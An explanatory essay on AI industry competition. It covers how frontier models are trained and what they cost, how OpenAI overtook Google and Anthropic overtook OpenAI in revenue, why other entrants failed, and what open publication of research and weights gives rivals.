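# Whether newcomers can overtake established AI labs, and what open publication has to do with it

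## What do "frontier", "newcomer", "overtaking" and "open publication" mean?

General-purpose AI models are computer programs that write text and software, answer questions and carry out tasks on a computer. A few organisations, usually companies, build the most capable ones and sell them through assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The industry calls these organisations labs. The *frontier* is the highest level of general capability that any model has reached by a given date. New labs keep trying to reach it or to pass the labs already there. How far they get depends partly on money and computing hardware, and partly on how much they can learn from the leading labs.

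### How a lab makes a frontier model

A language model is a neural network, which consists of a very large number of simple calculating units joined by connections of varying strength. Each strength is a number, called a *weight* or parameter. Training sets the weights automatically and takes a lot of *compute*. Compute is the computing work, measured in arithmetic operations, that a lab does to train models, run experiments and serve users.

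Most leading labs keep the details private, so the clearest view of the process comes from a lab that publishes them. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) documents every stage of building six models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. The largest has about 375 billion weights and uses about 23 billion of them to process any one token (a word or a piece of a word).

The work starts with *pretraining*. The network processes web pages, code, mathematics and scientific papers, 15.1 trillion tokens in this case, and predicts each token from the ones before it. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct token more likely. This stage uses most of the training compute and gives the model most of its knowledge. The K2 Team followed it with a shorter "mid-training" stage on 1.9 trillion tokens, chosen more carefully, which also increased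 the amount of text the model can handle at once from 8,000 tokens to 512,000.

*Post-training* turns the result into a useful model. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program scores the outcome, and training adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. The K2 Team trained five specialist models this way, for work such as searching and using software tools. It merged them into one model, then fine-tuned it on examples of good answers. All of this took 13.3 days.

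A common rule of thumb is that pretraining takes six operations per active weight per token. For the largest K2 model, that is 6 × 23.6 billion × 15.1 trillion, or about 2 × 10²⁴ operations. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, converts operations into dollars by dividing them by the number a chip actually performs in an hour and multiplying by the hourly rent. Under the study's assumptions about chips and rents, K2's pretraining would cost between $3 million and $12 million. The actual cost may well be different, but the estimate gives the order of magnitude for a single run in which every choice has already been made.

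Labs spend much more on deciding how to train a model than on the final training run. Before that run, they train small models to see which ideas still work at larger scale, generate and test data, and build models that they never release. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and Denain and Wu estimate that the final runs behind its released models accounted for only 9.6% of it. For two smaller Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai, they estimate 22.6% and 12.3%. Three companies are a small sample and the error bars are wide, but final runs took a minority of the spending at all three, despite their very different sizes. The experiments improve *algorithmic efficiency*, which is how much capability a lab gets from a given amount of compute. A rival that finds out what worked can skip many of them.

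Every stage involves data and people. Workers collect, clean and label training material, and researchers decide what to try next and judge the results. Software does a growing share of both jobs. The K2 Team's pipelines generated about 10 trillion tokens of artificial pretraining text. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of AI coding agents, valued at list prices, was recently doubling about every month. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

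Then the lab has to run the model for customers, which is called serving or inference. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and training and half for serving. It puts OpenAI's capacity at the end of that year at the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, and that of Elon Musk's xAI, the smallest of the five labs covered, at 0.6 million. A lab doesn't have to own its hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, while Google and Meta use hardware owned by the parent company. Renting is still expensive. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's computing bill was almost $10 billion between July and September 2026.

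### Incumbents, newcomers and followers

An *incumbent* is a firm established at or near the frontier when another tries to enter. A *newcomer*, or entrant, is an organisation that starts building frontier models after others are established there. A *follower* is any lab, old or new, whose best model is behind the frontier. Its *lag* is how long it takes to reach a level of capability after the leader does.

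These words describe a firm's position at a given date, and the same firm can hold each position in turn. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and a newcomer, when Google was long established in the field. By the time former OpenAI leaders formed Anthropic in 2021, OpenAI was an incumbent. In June 2026, ABC News' *AI companies are barreling toward huge Wall Street debuts* (2026) described OpenAI as "playing catch-up" to Anthropic. A rich old company can also be a follower for years.

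The main labs in December 2026 are these:

| Lab | Founded | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 2010 | Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and merged it with its own Google Brain team in 2023 |
| OpenAI | 2015 | Maker of ChatGPT |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Maker of Claude |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 2023 | Part of SpaceX since February 2026 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 2025 | Meta has had an AI research lab since 2013 |
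| Z.ai | 2019 | China; formerly Zhipu AI |
| MiniMax | 2021 | China |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | China |
| Moonshot AI | 2023 | China; maker of the Kimi models |
| Alibaba's Qwen team | 2023 | China; the date is that of the first Qwen models |
| Mistral AI | 2023 | France |
| Thinking Machines Lab | 2025 | United States |

Thinking Machines Lab is the clearest example of a newcomer on the list. Mira Murati, a former OpenAI executive, founded it, and it released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026 (Ghaffary, 2026). But a newcomer isn't necessarily trying to overtake the established labs. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), the company was concentrating on models that customers can adapt, not on beating OpenAI and Anthropic on benchmarks.

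### Three meanings of overtaking

When people say that one lab has overtaken another, they may mean that it has a more capable model, more revenue or users, or a lasting lead. A lab can have any one of these without the others.

One measure of capability is the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), a single scale that Epoch AI builds from 41 benchmarks, or standard tests. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. A model's expected score on a benchmark is 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))), so good results on hard tests count for more. Only differences on the scale are meaningful. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

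The index has the same weaknesses as the tests it is based on. Labs can tune a model to do well on those tests, and Epoch AI sees some signs that makers of freely downloadable models do this more than others. That would make their models look closer to the frontier than they are. Google DeepMind paid for the study behind the method but has no rights over the index.

Fast-growing companies often quote their revenue as a *run rate*, which is recent revenue multiplied up to a yearly figure, for instance one month's sales times twelve. Anthropic's "annualized" $47 billion, which ABC News reported in June 2026, is a run rate. It shows how fast the company was bringing in money at that time, not what it had earned over a year.

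A lab can be close to the frontier on benchmarks but far behind in sales. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI. Yet Chinese labs are among the main suppliers of downloadable models, and by Epoch AI's figures the best downloadable models have trailed the frontier by an average of only four months since January 2026.

A lasting lead is harder to define. A lab that tops the index for six weeks, until a competitor's next release, has overtaken only in capability. A reasonable test is whether the lab is still ahead after its rivals have had time to respond with new models. Economists would expect this to depend heavily on *complementary assets*, the things besides the invention that a firm needs in order to profit from it, such as data centres, customers and distribution. A billion existing users are much harder for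 rivals to match than a clever training method, which may spread to other labs.

### Degrees of disclosure

In economics, a *spillover* is a benefit that one firm's research gives to others who did not pay for it. *Appropriability* is how much of an invention's profits the inventor can keep rather than lose to imitators. Disclosure generally increases spillovers and may reduce appropriability, but how much depends on what the lab reveals.

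*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) proposed a scale of six levels of access to a model, from fully closed to fully open. A rival lab can also learn useful things without access to the model, so the scale below adds demonstrations and papers. It runs roughly from the disclosure that helps a rival least to the one that helps most.

| What the lab discloses | What a rival can do with it | What the rival still lacks |
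|---|---|---|
| A demonstration that something works | Stop doubting, and put its effort there | Any account of how |
| A product open to queries | Study how the model behaves and collect its answers | The weights and the method |
| A paper with results only | See what scores are within reach | The method |
| A paper with the full method | Rebuild the technique without repeating the search | Working code, data, compute |
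| Code | Inspect the design or rerun the training procedure | Data, compute |
| Weights | Run the model, alter it and, if the licence allows, sell it | Often, the means to make the next one |
| Training data, along with the rest | Reproduce the model, or change one ingredient and train again | Compute |

The table's rows are ordered roughly by how much a rival gains, with exceptions, and labs do not move through them in order. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) argues against ranking openness on a single scale, because computing hardware, data, code and weights can each be open to a different degree, and different people often control them. For example, Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling's weights under a permissive licence, but its documentation of the training data has "almost nothing of interest in it" (Willison, 2026, *Inkling*).

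Even the top row has some value. Denain and Wu list merely knowing that something is possible as one way followers save on experiments.

If rivals can query a model, they can copy some of its abilities through *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The rival sends a large number of questions, stores the answers and fine-tunes its own model to imitate them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some researchers have obtained highly capable models from as few as 1,000 such examples, although they started from models that were already pretrained. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. Sellers can defend themselves to some degree by closing accounts or withholding part of the output. OpenAI, for example, does not show customers its models' raw reasoning. Because distillation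 needs a stronger model to copy, it cannot by itself take a lab beyond the frontier.

Papers vary widely in how much they disclose. Many technical reports and "model cards", the summaries that labs issue with a new model, give benchmark scores and a general description of the data. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) finds that these are typically insufficient for replication. A paper that gives the full method can let other labs reuse its design choices. The K2 Team took the layer sizes of three of its models from Alibaba's Qwen3 and, for its two largest, followed a design that DeepSeek had published, so it could skip some decisions that other labs had already spent money to settle.

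Nobel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of code. Inference code runs a finished model and shows how its parts fit together. Training code shows how the model was made, and a rival needs it to repeat the work. Labs that release weights often supply only the inference code.

*Open weights* means the release of a model's trained parameters for anyone to download and run, with or without the training method. A lab cannot withdraw the weights once people have downloaded them. Journalists and companies often call open-weight models "open source", but that term properly implies that the code and enough information about the data are also available, under a licence with few restrictions. Meta's Llama licence was more restrictive, since it required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission.

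A rival that downloads a model's weights can use them as a product, generate training data with them and study them. Axios reported that Thinking Machines Lab used data generated by open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in the last phase of training Inkling. When Inkling's own weights came out, outsiders could study them too. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka described its architecture down to the short convolutions (a filtering operation over neighbouring tokens) inside each block of the network. Weights do not directly reveal which training data was used, in what proportions, or which experiments failed.

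*K2-Horizon* is at the most open end of the scale. Besides the weights of all six models, the K2 Team released 21.6 terabytes of training data, 380 checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), the logs of 58 training runs and 17 repositories of code. It did not release all the later-stage data, but it published the software that regenerates it. A well-staffed newcomer with its own chips could start from any checkpoint, change one thing and see what happens.

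## Has a newcomer overtaken an established lab?

Newcomers have overtaken established labs at least twice. OpenAI, a newcomer in 2015, passed Google in language models and then released a chatbot that far more people used than Google's. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff started in 2021, passed OpenAI in quarterly revenue in 2026. But Google's models are among the strongest again, and OpenAI's best model is roughly level with Anthropic's. Most other newcomers did worse. Some gave up their teams to larger companies, and others have stayed behind the frontier for years.

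### How OpenAI passed Google

In 2015 Google looked very hard to catch. It owned DeepMind, ran a second large research group called Google Brain, designed its own AI chips and could pay for all of it from its search engine's profits. OpenAI was a nonprofit whose backers had pledged $1 billion, most of which it never received.

The invention behind OpenAI's rise came from Google. In June 2017 eight of its researchers published *Attention Is All You Need*, which described a neural network design called the *transformer*. The best translation programs until then were mostly recurrent networks. These read a sentence one word at a time and carry a running summary forward, so the hundredth word has to wait for the ninety-nine before it. A transformer can process all the tokens of a training text at once. For each token, the network calculates three lists of numbers: a query q, a key k and a value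 v. It compares the query of token i with the key of every token j, and turns the results into weights that add up to one:

a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

Here d is the length of the query and key lists. The output for token i is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight, so the output for a pronoun can depend heavily on the noun it refers to, even if that noun is far away. In practice, the design was faster because it made good use of graphics chips, which do many multiplications in parallel. Google's larger model beat the best published score for English–German translation after three and a half days of training on eight chips. The paper gave the full method, and Google also released code.

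In April 2017, Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever at OpenAI trained a recurrent network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. They found that one of its units tracked whether a review was positive or negative, although the network had not been trained to do so. This suggested that a network could learn other things just by predicting enough text. Radford and colleagues then tried the same idea with a transformer. Their first GPT model ("generative pre-trained transformer") appeared in June 2018, with 117 million weights and a training set of about 7,000 unpublished books. After some further training on each task, it improved on the best known results in 9 of 12 language tests.

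Four months later Google's BERT, also a transformer, beat GPT on the main set of tests used for both. So the paper alone did not put OpenAI ahead. OpenAI got ahead by making the design much larger. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights in 2019, and GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. Microsoft's first investment, $1 billion in 2019, helped pay for the computing.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues published in January 2020, gave a reason for that spending. They found that a model's prediction error (its "loss") falls roughly in proportion to N^(−0.076), where N is the number of weights, as long as data and training time are not limiting it. Doubling the weights therefore cuts the loss by only about 5%, but the relationship held over several orders of magnitude, so a lab could estimate a much bigger model's loss before paying to train it.

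Google had models comparable to OpenAI's but kept them in-house. Its researchers described a chatbot called Meena in January 2020 and a successor, LaMDA, in 2021. Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, who had worked on them, reportedly pressed for a public release and left in 2021 after managers refused. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users two months later. Google rushed out a competitor, Bard, whose first advertisement contained a factual error.

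Google's recovery took about three years. It merged its two research groups in April 2023, released the first Gemini models that December and brought Shazeer back in 2024. After Gemini 3 came out in November 2025 and led many benchmarks, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red", the phrase Google's management had reportedly used after ChatGPT came out. Throughout, Google had its own chips, a profitable business and products with billions of users. These complementary assets did not prevent it from falling behind, but they probably gave it the means to catch up.

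OpenAI's lead in capability was therefore temporary, but its lead in users has lasted longer. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in the autumn of 2026, according to *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元* (杨, 2026). OpenAI's total revenue has never come close to Google's.

### Would OpenAI have risen without the transformer paper?

If Google had kept the transformer secret, OpenAI would have lost a good deal, judging by its own experiments. When Radford and colleagues replaced the transformer in GPT with a recurrent network and kept the rest of the method, the average test score fell by 5.6 points. Kaplan and colleagues later found that recurrent networks matched transformers on the first words of a passage but did worse on later words. Recurrent networks are also hard to train in parallel, so a model the size of GPT-3 would have taken far longer to build, and perhaps no one would have tried.

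The secret probably wouldn't have lasted, though. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio had already published attention in 2014, as an addition to a recurrent network. In May 2017, a month before the transformer paper, researchers at Facebook published a translation system that dropped recurrence, also so that training could run in parallel. Combining the two ideas was a real invention, but many capable people were close to it. Departing staff could also have taken the idea to other labs. All eight inventors eventually left Google, and one, Łukasz Kaiser, went to OpenAI. A delay of one to three years seems reasonable, but that is only a guess.

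Google might not have used those years. It had the transformer, the chips and a working chatbot well before ChatGPT, but chose not to release the chatbot. Secrecy would not have changed its reasons, and with fewer competitors it might have waited even longer. Without open publication, OpenAI would probably still have risen, but later and perhaps with a somewhat different design. Publication saved OpenAI time and money, but OpenAI itself decided to scale up and release a product.

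A serious objection to this conclusion is that a short delay can put a newcomer out of business, even if it would hardly matter to a company like Google. OpenAI was short of money, and Microsoft invested five months after GPT-2 had shown what a scaled-up transformer could do. Without results like that, OpenAI might have run out of money before it could find another route.

Google holds a patent on the transformer but has not publicly enforced it against anyone, so the patent has not visibly kept competitors away.

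### How Anthropic passed OpenAI

Anthropic's founders already knew how to build large language models and did not need to learn it from papers. Dario Amodei had led research at OpenAI, Tom Brown was the first author of the GPT-3 paper, and Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish had worked out the scaling laws. They knew what a large model cost and which experiments had already failed, but they lacked computing capacity.

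Anthropic raised $124 million in 2021 and $580 million in 2022, most of the second sum from the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried and associates. Funding on the scale of a frontier lab came in 2023, when Amazon committed up to $4 billion and Google up to $2 billion. Both later added more. They also supply Anthropic with computing and sell its Claude models to their own cloud customers, so a small company could reach many businesses without building a sales force as large as theirs.

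OpenAI's contract with Microsoft made it harder for OpenAI to sell through several clouds. 杨 reports that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said in November 2026 that the contract had restricted the company and that Anthropic's success had shown how powerful sales through several clouds could be. Friar was explaining her own company's weaker sales, so her account deserves some caution. But it fits the order of events, since Claude was on sale through several large clouds well before OpenAI's models were.

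The two companies also had different customers. ChatGPT's early growth came from individuals, many of whom pay nothing. Anthropic concentrated on businesses, especially software developers, who use a model for hours and pay for the amount they use. In early 2025 it released Claude Code, a program that carries out coding tasks by itself. The investor blog inter.capital puts the product's run rate at $1 billion in November 2025 and $2.5 billion by February 2026. That was only part of the total, since other companies also paid Anthropic to run their own coding tools on Claude.

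You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, suggest that coding agents reached a critical threshold around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Anthropic's run rate grew from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, then more than tripled in the first three months of 2026. They compare the jump to ChatGPT's, which also turned a niche technology into a mass product. On this account, Anthropic was strongest in coding when coding agents became good enough for companies to pay heavily for them. It is hard to say how much of that was foresight and how much was luck.

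Anthropic's listing documents give its actual revenue, as Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand*, reports:

| Period | Anthropic's revenue |
|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million |
| 2024 | $386 million |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion |
| January to June 2026 | $16.3 billion |

Anthropic's valuation passed OpenAI's for the first time in spring 2026, when it raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street*. Its IPO in November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

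### Who leads in revenue now?

Anthropic's quarterly revenue first exceeded OpenAI's in the second quarter of 2026. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports $11.6 billion for Anthropic and $6.7 billion for OpenAI. In the third quarter, the figures were about $17 billion and $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Anthropic's figures appear in a regulatory filing. OpenAI is still private, and its figures come mostly from people who heard them on investor calls.

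The run rates are more confusing. For Anthropic, reports gave $65 billion at the end of July and more than $100 billion in September, while a filing in November gave $81 billion. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, explains the calculation in that filing:

run rate = 13 × (usage fees over the last 28 days) + 12 × (monthly subscription fees)

The $81 billion figure is for 31 October. Ehsan works back from it to about $71 billion on 30 September, well short of $100 billion. The quarterly accounts also suggest that the run rate was below $100 billion. Anthropic's revenue from July to September was $16.96 billion. At a rate of $100 billion a year, September alone would have brought in $8.3 billion, leaving an average of $4.3 billion each for July and August. That is about $52 billion a year, but the run rate had reportedly reached $65 billion by the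 end of July. The September reports were either wrong or described something other than the run rate in the filing, such as a forecast.

OpenAI's reported revenue also changed, but because of accounting rather than lost sales. In September several outlets reported a run rate of about $70 billion, and in October *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) corrected it to $50 billion. When a customer buys $100 of Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and lists the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. It had produced the $70 billion figure for investors who wanted its sales counted the way Anthropic counts them.

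Both methods comply with US accounting rules. The choice depends on whether the lab or the cloud company is really the seller, meaning which of them controls the relationship with the customer and answers for the service. But the choice changes the size of the gap a great deal. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) cites a person familiar with Anthropic's finances who said that OpenAI's method would lower Anthropic's figure by 6–10%. Applying that to the end of September gives this comparison:

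| Method | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Each company's own | about $71 billion | $50 billion |
| Both count only their own share | $64–67 billion | $50 billion |
| Both count the full price of partner sales | about $71 billion | about $70 billion |

By the last method, the two companies were practically level. Oddly, the change of method adds 40% to OpenAI's figure but takes no more than 10% off Anthropic's. One likely reason is that Microsoft sells a lot of OpenAI's technology and passes on a small part of the price to OpenAI, while Anthropic's partners pass on most of it to Anthropic. If so, the last row includes a lot of money that OpenAI never receives, and the middle row is the better guide to what each lab has to spend.

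Since then the gap has widened, however it is measured. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI's run rate was still $50 billion at the end of November, about 20% below what it had hoped for. Anthropic had already reached $81 billion a month earlier. Even if OpenAI's figure is raised by the same 40%, Anthropic is ahead by more than $10 billion. The same adjustment would lift OpenAI's third-quarter revenue to about $14 billion, still less than Anthropic's $17 billion.

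Anthropic's losses are also much smaller when measured by operating results. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Its third-quarter net loss was $23.3 billion, but $21.9 billion of that was a non-cash charge, mostly for notes that holders can turn into shares and that had become more valuable. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports a net loss of $80.7 billion, which must be largely of the same kind, because Landymore puts the operating losses of Anthropic's entire history below $13.5 billion.

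Landymore puts OpenAI's operating loss in a single quarter at $13.5 billion. 孙 (2026), in *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿*, gives $10.9 billion for the third quarter, citing The Information. The lower figure may leave out some costs, such as staff pay in shares, because 孙's report describes the profit margin as "adjusted". Either loss exceeds the quarter's revenue.

Anthropic leads OpenAI in sales, but the two are roughly tied in capability as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, scored 174, against 169 for the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a five-point lead equals roughly four months of progress. Eight days after the release, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra had scored about the same as Fable 5.2.

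Anthropic's lead in sales may not last. Its growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and the company warned investors that growth might slow further. OpenAI has cut its prices, and Forlini cites reports that more software engineers are using its models as a result. Customers can leave quickly, and if sales disappoint, Anthropic will still have to pay for its computing. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, finds that it owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion.

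OpenAI has a large consumer business to fall back on. It had nearly 100 million paying users in the third quarter, and it has started showing ads to people who use ChatGPT for free. Its responses so far, including a new flagship model and lower prices in September, have not closed the gap, though the gap is only about half a year old.

### Entrants that sold their teams or stayed behind

Other newcomers of the same period started with similar advantages and ended up somewhere else:

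| Entrant | Founders | Product | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, 2021 | Shazeer and De Freitas, both from Google | Chatbots that play characters | Google rehired both in August 2024 and reportedly paid $2.7 billion in the deal |
| Adept, 2022 | David Luan, formerly of OpenAI and Google, and two inventors of the transformer | Software that carries out office tasks | Amazon hired Luan and much of the team in June 2024 |
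| Inflection, 2022 | Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, with Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman | Pi, a free chatbot | Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of the staff in March 2024 and paid about $650 million |
| Mistral, 2023 | Researchers from DeepMind and Meta | Models and services for businesses | Independent, but behind the frontier |
| xAI, 2023 | Elon Musk, with researchers from several leading labs | Grok | Now part of SpaceX, and behind the frontier |

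Inflection is the hardest case to explain away. It had raised about $1.5 billion from investors including Nvidia and Microsoft, and it was building a cluster of 22,000 H100 chips, which was very large for 2023. Twelve days before the move to Microsoft, it announced a model that it said came close to GPT-4 with 40% of the training compute. Even if the claim was true, Inflection's chatbot, Pi, earned almost nothing. The company could not keep paying for larger and larger models with investors' money alone, while Microsoft could afford to build them.

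Millions of people used Character.AI's chatbots, many of them for long stretches, but most did not pay, and each conversation cost the company money. After its founders left, Character.AI largely gave up training its own large models from scratch. Adept set out in 2022 to build agents that operate a computer, but the models of that time made too many mistakes for that kind of work. Roughly the same idea made money for Anthropic and OpenAI three or four years later.

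In all three deals the buyer hired the people and licensed the technology, while the company continued to exist. Antitrust authorities in Britain and the United States examined several such arrangements because they can have much the same effect as a takeover. The deals also transferred the newcomer's knowledge to an incumbent. After his challenge to Google failed, Shazeer became one of the technical leaders of Gemini and contributed to Google's recovery.

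Mistral stayed independent. It quickly built good small models, released many of their weights and found customers among European companies and governments that prefer a European supplier. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion, which is enough for a healthy business, but Anthropic raised $13 billion in the same month. xAI was not short of money. It built a cluster of 100,000 chips in Memphis in about four months in 2024, and Grok 4 was near the top of several benchmarks in July 2025 but did not stay there. xAI also never won business customers on Anthropic's scale. It had a lot of compute for a newcomer but little compared with the incumbents, and it was the smallest of the five labs in Epoch AI's estimates.

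Meta shows that an established lab can fall behind even with plenty of money and chips. In July 2024, its largest Llama model came close to the best closed models. The next generation, released in April 2025, disappointed developers, and critics found that Meta had entered a specially tuned version in a popular ranking. Meta then spent $14.3 billion on a 49% stake in the data company Scale AI, hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, and reorganised its researchers under him. Since Meta had enough compute, its research choices and organisation are the more likely causes, though outsiders can't separate their effects.

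### The research-first start-ups

Some newer companies have raised very large sums before having much to sell. Their founders argue that the established labs are all improving the same approach, and that a small team with a better idea could overtake them.

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They said the company would build only a safe system more capable than humans, and sell nothing until it had done so. By April 2025 it had raised $3 billion, the last part at a valuation of $32 billion. Gross left for Meta that summer. Sutskever has argued that current models generalise much worse than people do, and that the field needs new principles of learning more than larger clusters. The company has kept its methods secret, so it is very hard for outsiders to judge whether its approach will work.

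Ineffable Intelligence has a more definite plan. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, raised about $1 billion for the company in early 2026. Language models learn mainly by imitating human text, and Silver thinks this limits them to roughly what humans already know. He wants to build systems that learn from the results of their own actions. The precedent is AlphaZero, which started with only the rules of Go and chess, played against itself and became stronger than any human. A program can compute who has won a game of Go, but most real-world tasks have no such clear score, and the plan depends on overcoming that problem.

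Flapping Airplanes, which raised $180 million in January 2026, works on learning from less data. A child learns to speak from a tiny fraction of the trillions of tokens a language model needs, so a more data-efficient method must in some sense exist. Nobody has yet shown that such a method can run on today's chips at a reasonable cost. If Flapping Airplanes found one, the company would do best in fields where data is scarce, such as robotics or specialised science.

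The other two newcomers are more conventional. Reflection AI, founded by the former DeepMind researchers Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, raised $2 billion in October 2025 to build open-weight frontier models in the United States as an alternative to Chinese ones. Thinking Machines Lab raised $2 billion in July 2025 at a valuation of $12 billion. Several of its founders have since left for Meta and OpenAI, but it has a service for adapting models and its own model, Inkling. It has produced the most of the five, and it isn't trying to beat the leaders on benchmarks. None of the five has overtaken an established lab.

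Simple arithmetic helps explain the prices investors pay for companies with few or no sales. Landymore gives about $1.5 trillion as Anthropic's value at its listing. An investor who buys into Safe Superintelligence at a $32 billion valuation breaks even, on average, if the company has about a 2% chance of reaching Anthropic's value. The required chance rises to about 4% if later fundraising halves the investor's share, and it rises further because the money is tied up for years. The downside has also been fairly mild. Investors in Inflection and Character.AI reportedly got back at least what they put in, because a large company wanted the team.

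This argument relies on invented odds, and small errors in them matter a lot. At a 1% chance, the same investment loses most of its value on average. The argument also assumes that a company that reaches the frontier will stay valuable. Jonathan Tower, a venture investor whom Forlini interviewed about Anthropic, warned that AI could be hugely important and still lose its investors a great deal of money. That warning would apply even more to a company with no revenue than to Anthropic, which has $17 billion of quarterly revenue.

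### What separates the winners from the rest?

With so few cases, the comparison can rule out some simple explanations but can't prove any. Founders' experience, for example, doesn't explain why some of the companies that raised the money succeeded and others failed. OpenAI and Anthropic had outstanding researchers, but so did every company in the table above. Two inventors of the transformer helped to start Adept, and a third started Character.AI. Experience may well be necessary to raise the money, however.

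Access to compute explains somewhat better which newcomers passed the leaders. OpenAI got compute from Microsoft, and Anthropic got it from Amazon and Google. No entrant so far has passed the leaders without a partner of that size, although DeepSeek came close in January 2025 with much less compute. But compute wasn't enough for xAI or Meta, and Inflection had a good supply of it when it gave up.

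Timing clearly helped both winners. OpenAI scaled up transformers while Google was still treating language models mainly as research, and Anthropic had a strong coding model when coding agents became useful. But being early hurt Adept, and it did not save Character.AI. Mistral and xAI started after ChatGPT, when every large technology company was already spending heavily, so they had less room to get ahead.

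The sharpest difference is that OpenAI and Anthropic had products whose revenue grew along with the cost of their models. ChatGPT subscriptions and Claude's usage fees helped fund the next round of training and made it easier to raise more money. Inflection's Pi had no such revenue, and Character.AI had little. This explanation may be partly circular, because better models also sell better, and part of Anthropic's success with developers reflects the quality of Claude. But Inflection's last model was reportedly near the frontier and earned almost nothing, so quality alone isn't enough to bring in revenue.

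This comparison covers only a few famous newcomers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, so success looks more common than it was. Many other start-ups tried to train large models in those years, and most are now too obscure to appear in any comparison. Some of them probably also had a paying product and good timing, which would weaken the pattern.

The answer also depends on the date of the comparison. In 2024 Anthropic's revenue was about a tenth of OpenAI's, so a list made at the end of that year would have put Anthropic among the companies that stayed behind.

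## Why do established firms sometimes lose to entrants?

Google had a head start in language models and still lost the lead. Economists have studied many similar cases in older industries and usually give one of two reasons. An established firm may have less to gain from a new technology than an entrant does, so it puts in less effort. Or it may try just as hard and do worse, because its staff have spent years learning to build something slightly different.

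### What does each firm stand to gain?

A firm's incentive to innovate is its profit with the new technology minus its profit without it. In a made-up example, an incumbent earns 10 a year from its current product, and an entrant earns nothing. A new technology would earn 14 for a firm that had the market to itself. If the entrant got it and the incumbent kept the old one, they would share the market and earn 5 each.

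In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow considered an incumbent that nobody threatens. If it already earns 10 and a new technology would raise that to 14, the incumbent gains only 4 from developing it. An entrant that displaces the incumbent gains all 14, so it would be willing to spend more than three times as much on research. Jean Tirole later called this the *replacement effect*, because most of the incumbent's new profit replaces profit it already had.

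An entrant can take the whole market only if its invention is good enough, or *drastic* in Arrow's terms. Suppose the usual way of making a product costs $10 a unit, and an inventor finds a cheaper one. If the inventor's most profitable price is $9, nobody can compete using the old process, and the invention is drastic. If that price is $12, the invention isn't drastic, because competition from the old process holds the price down to about $10. Arrow found that even when an invention isn't drastic, an outsider gains more from it than an unthreatened incumbent would. In the example, an entrant that had to share the market would gain 5, while the incumbent would gain 4.

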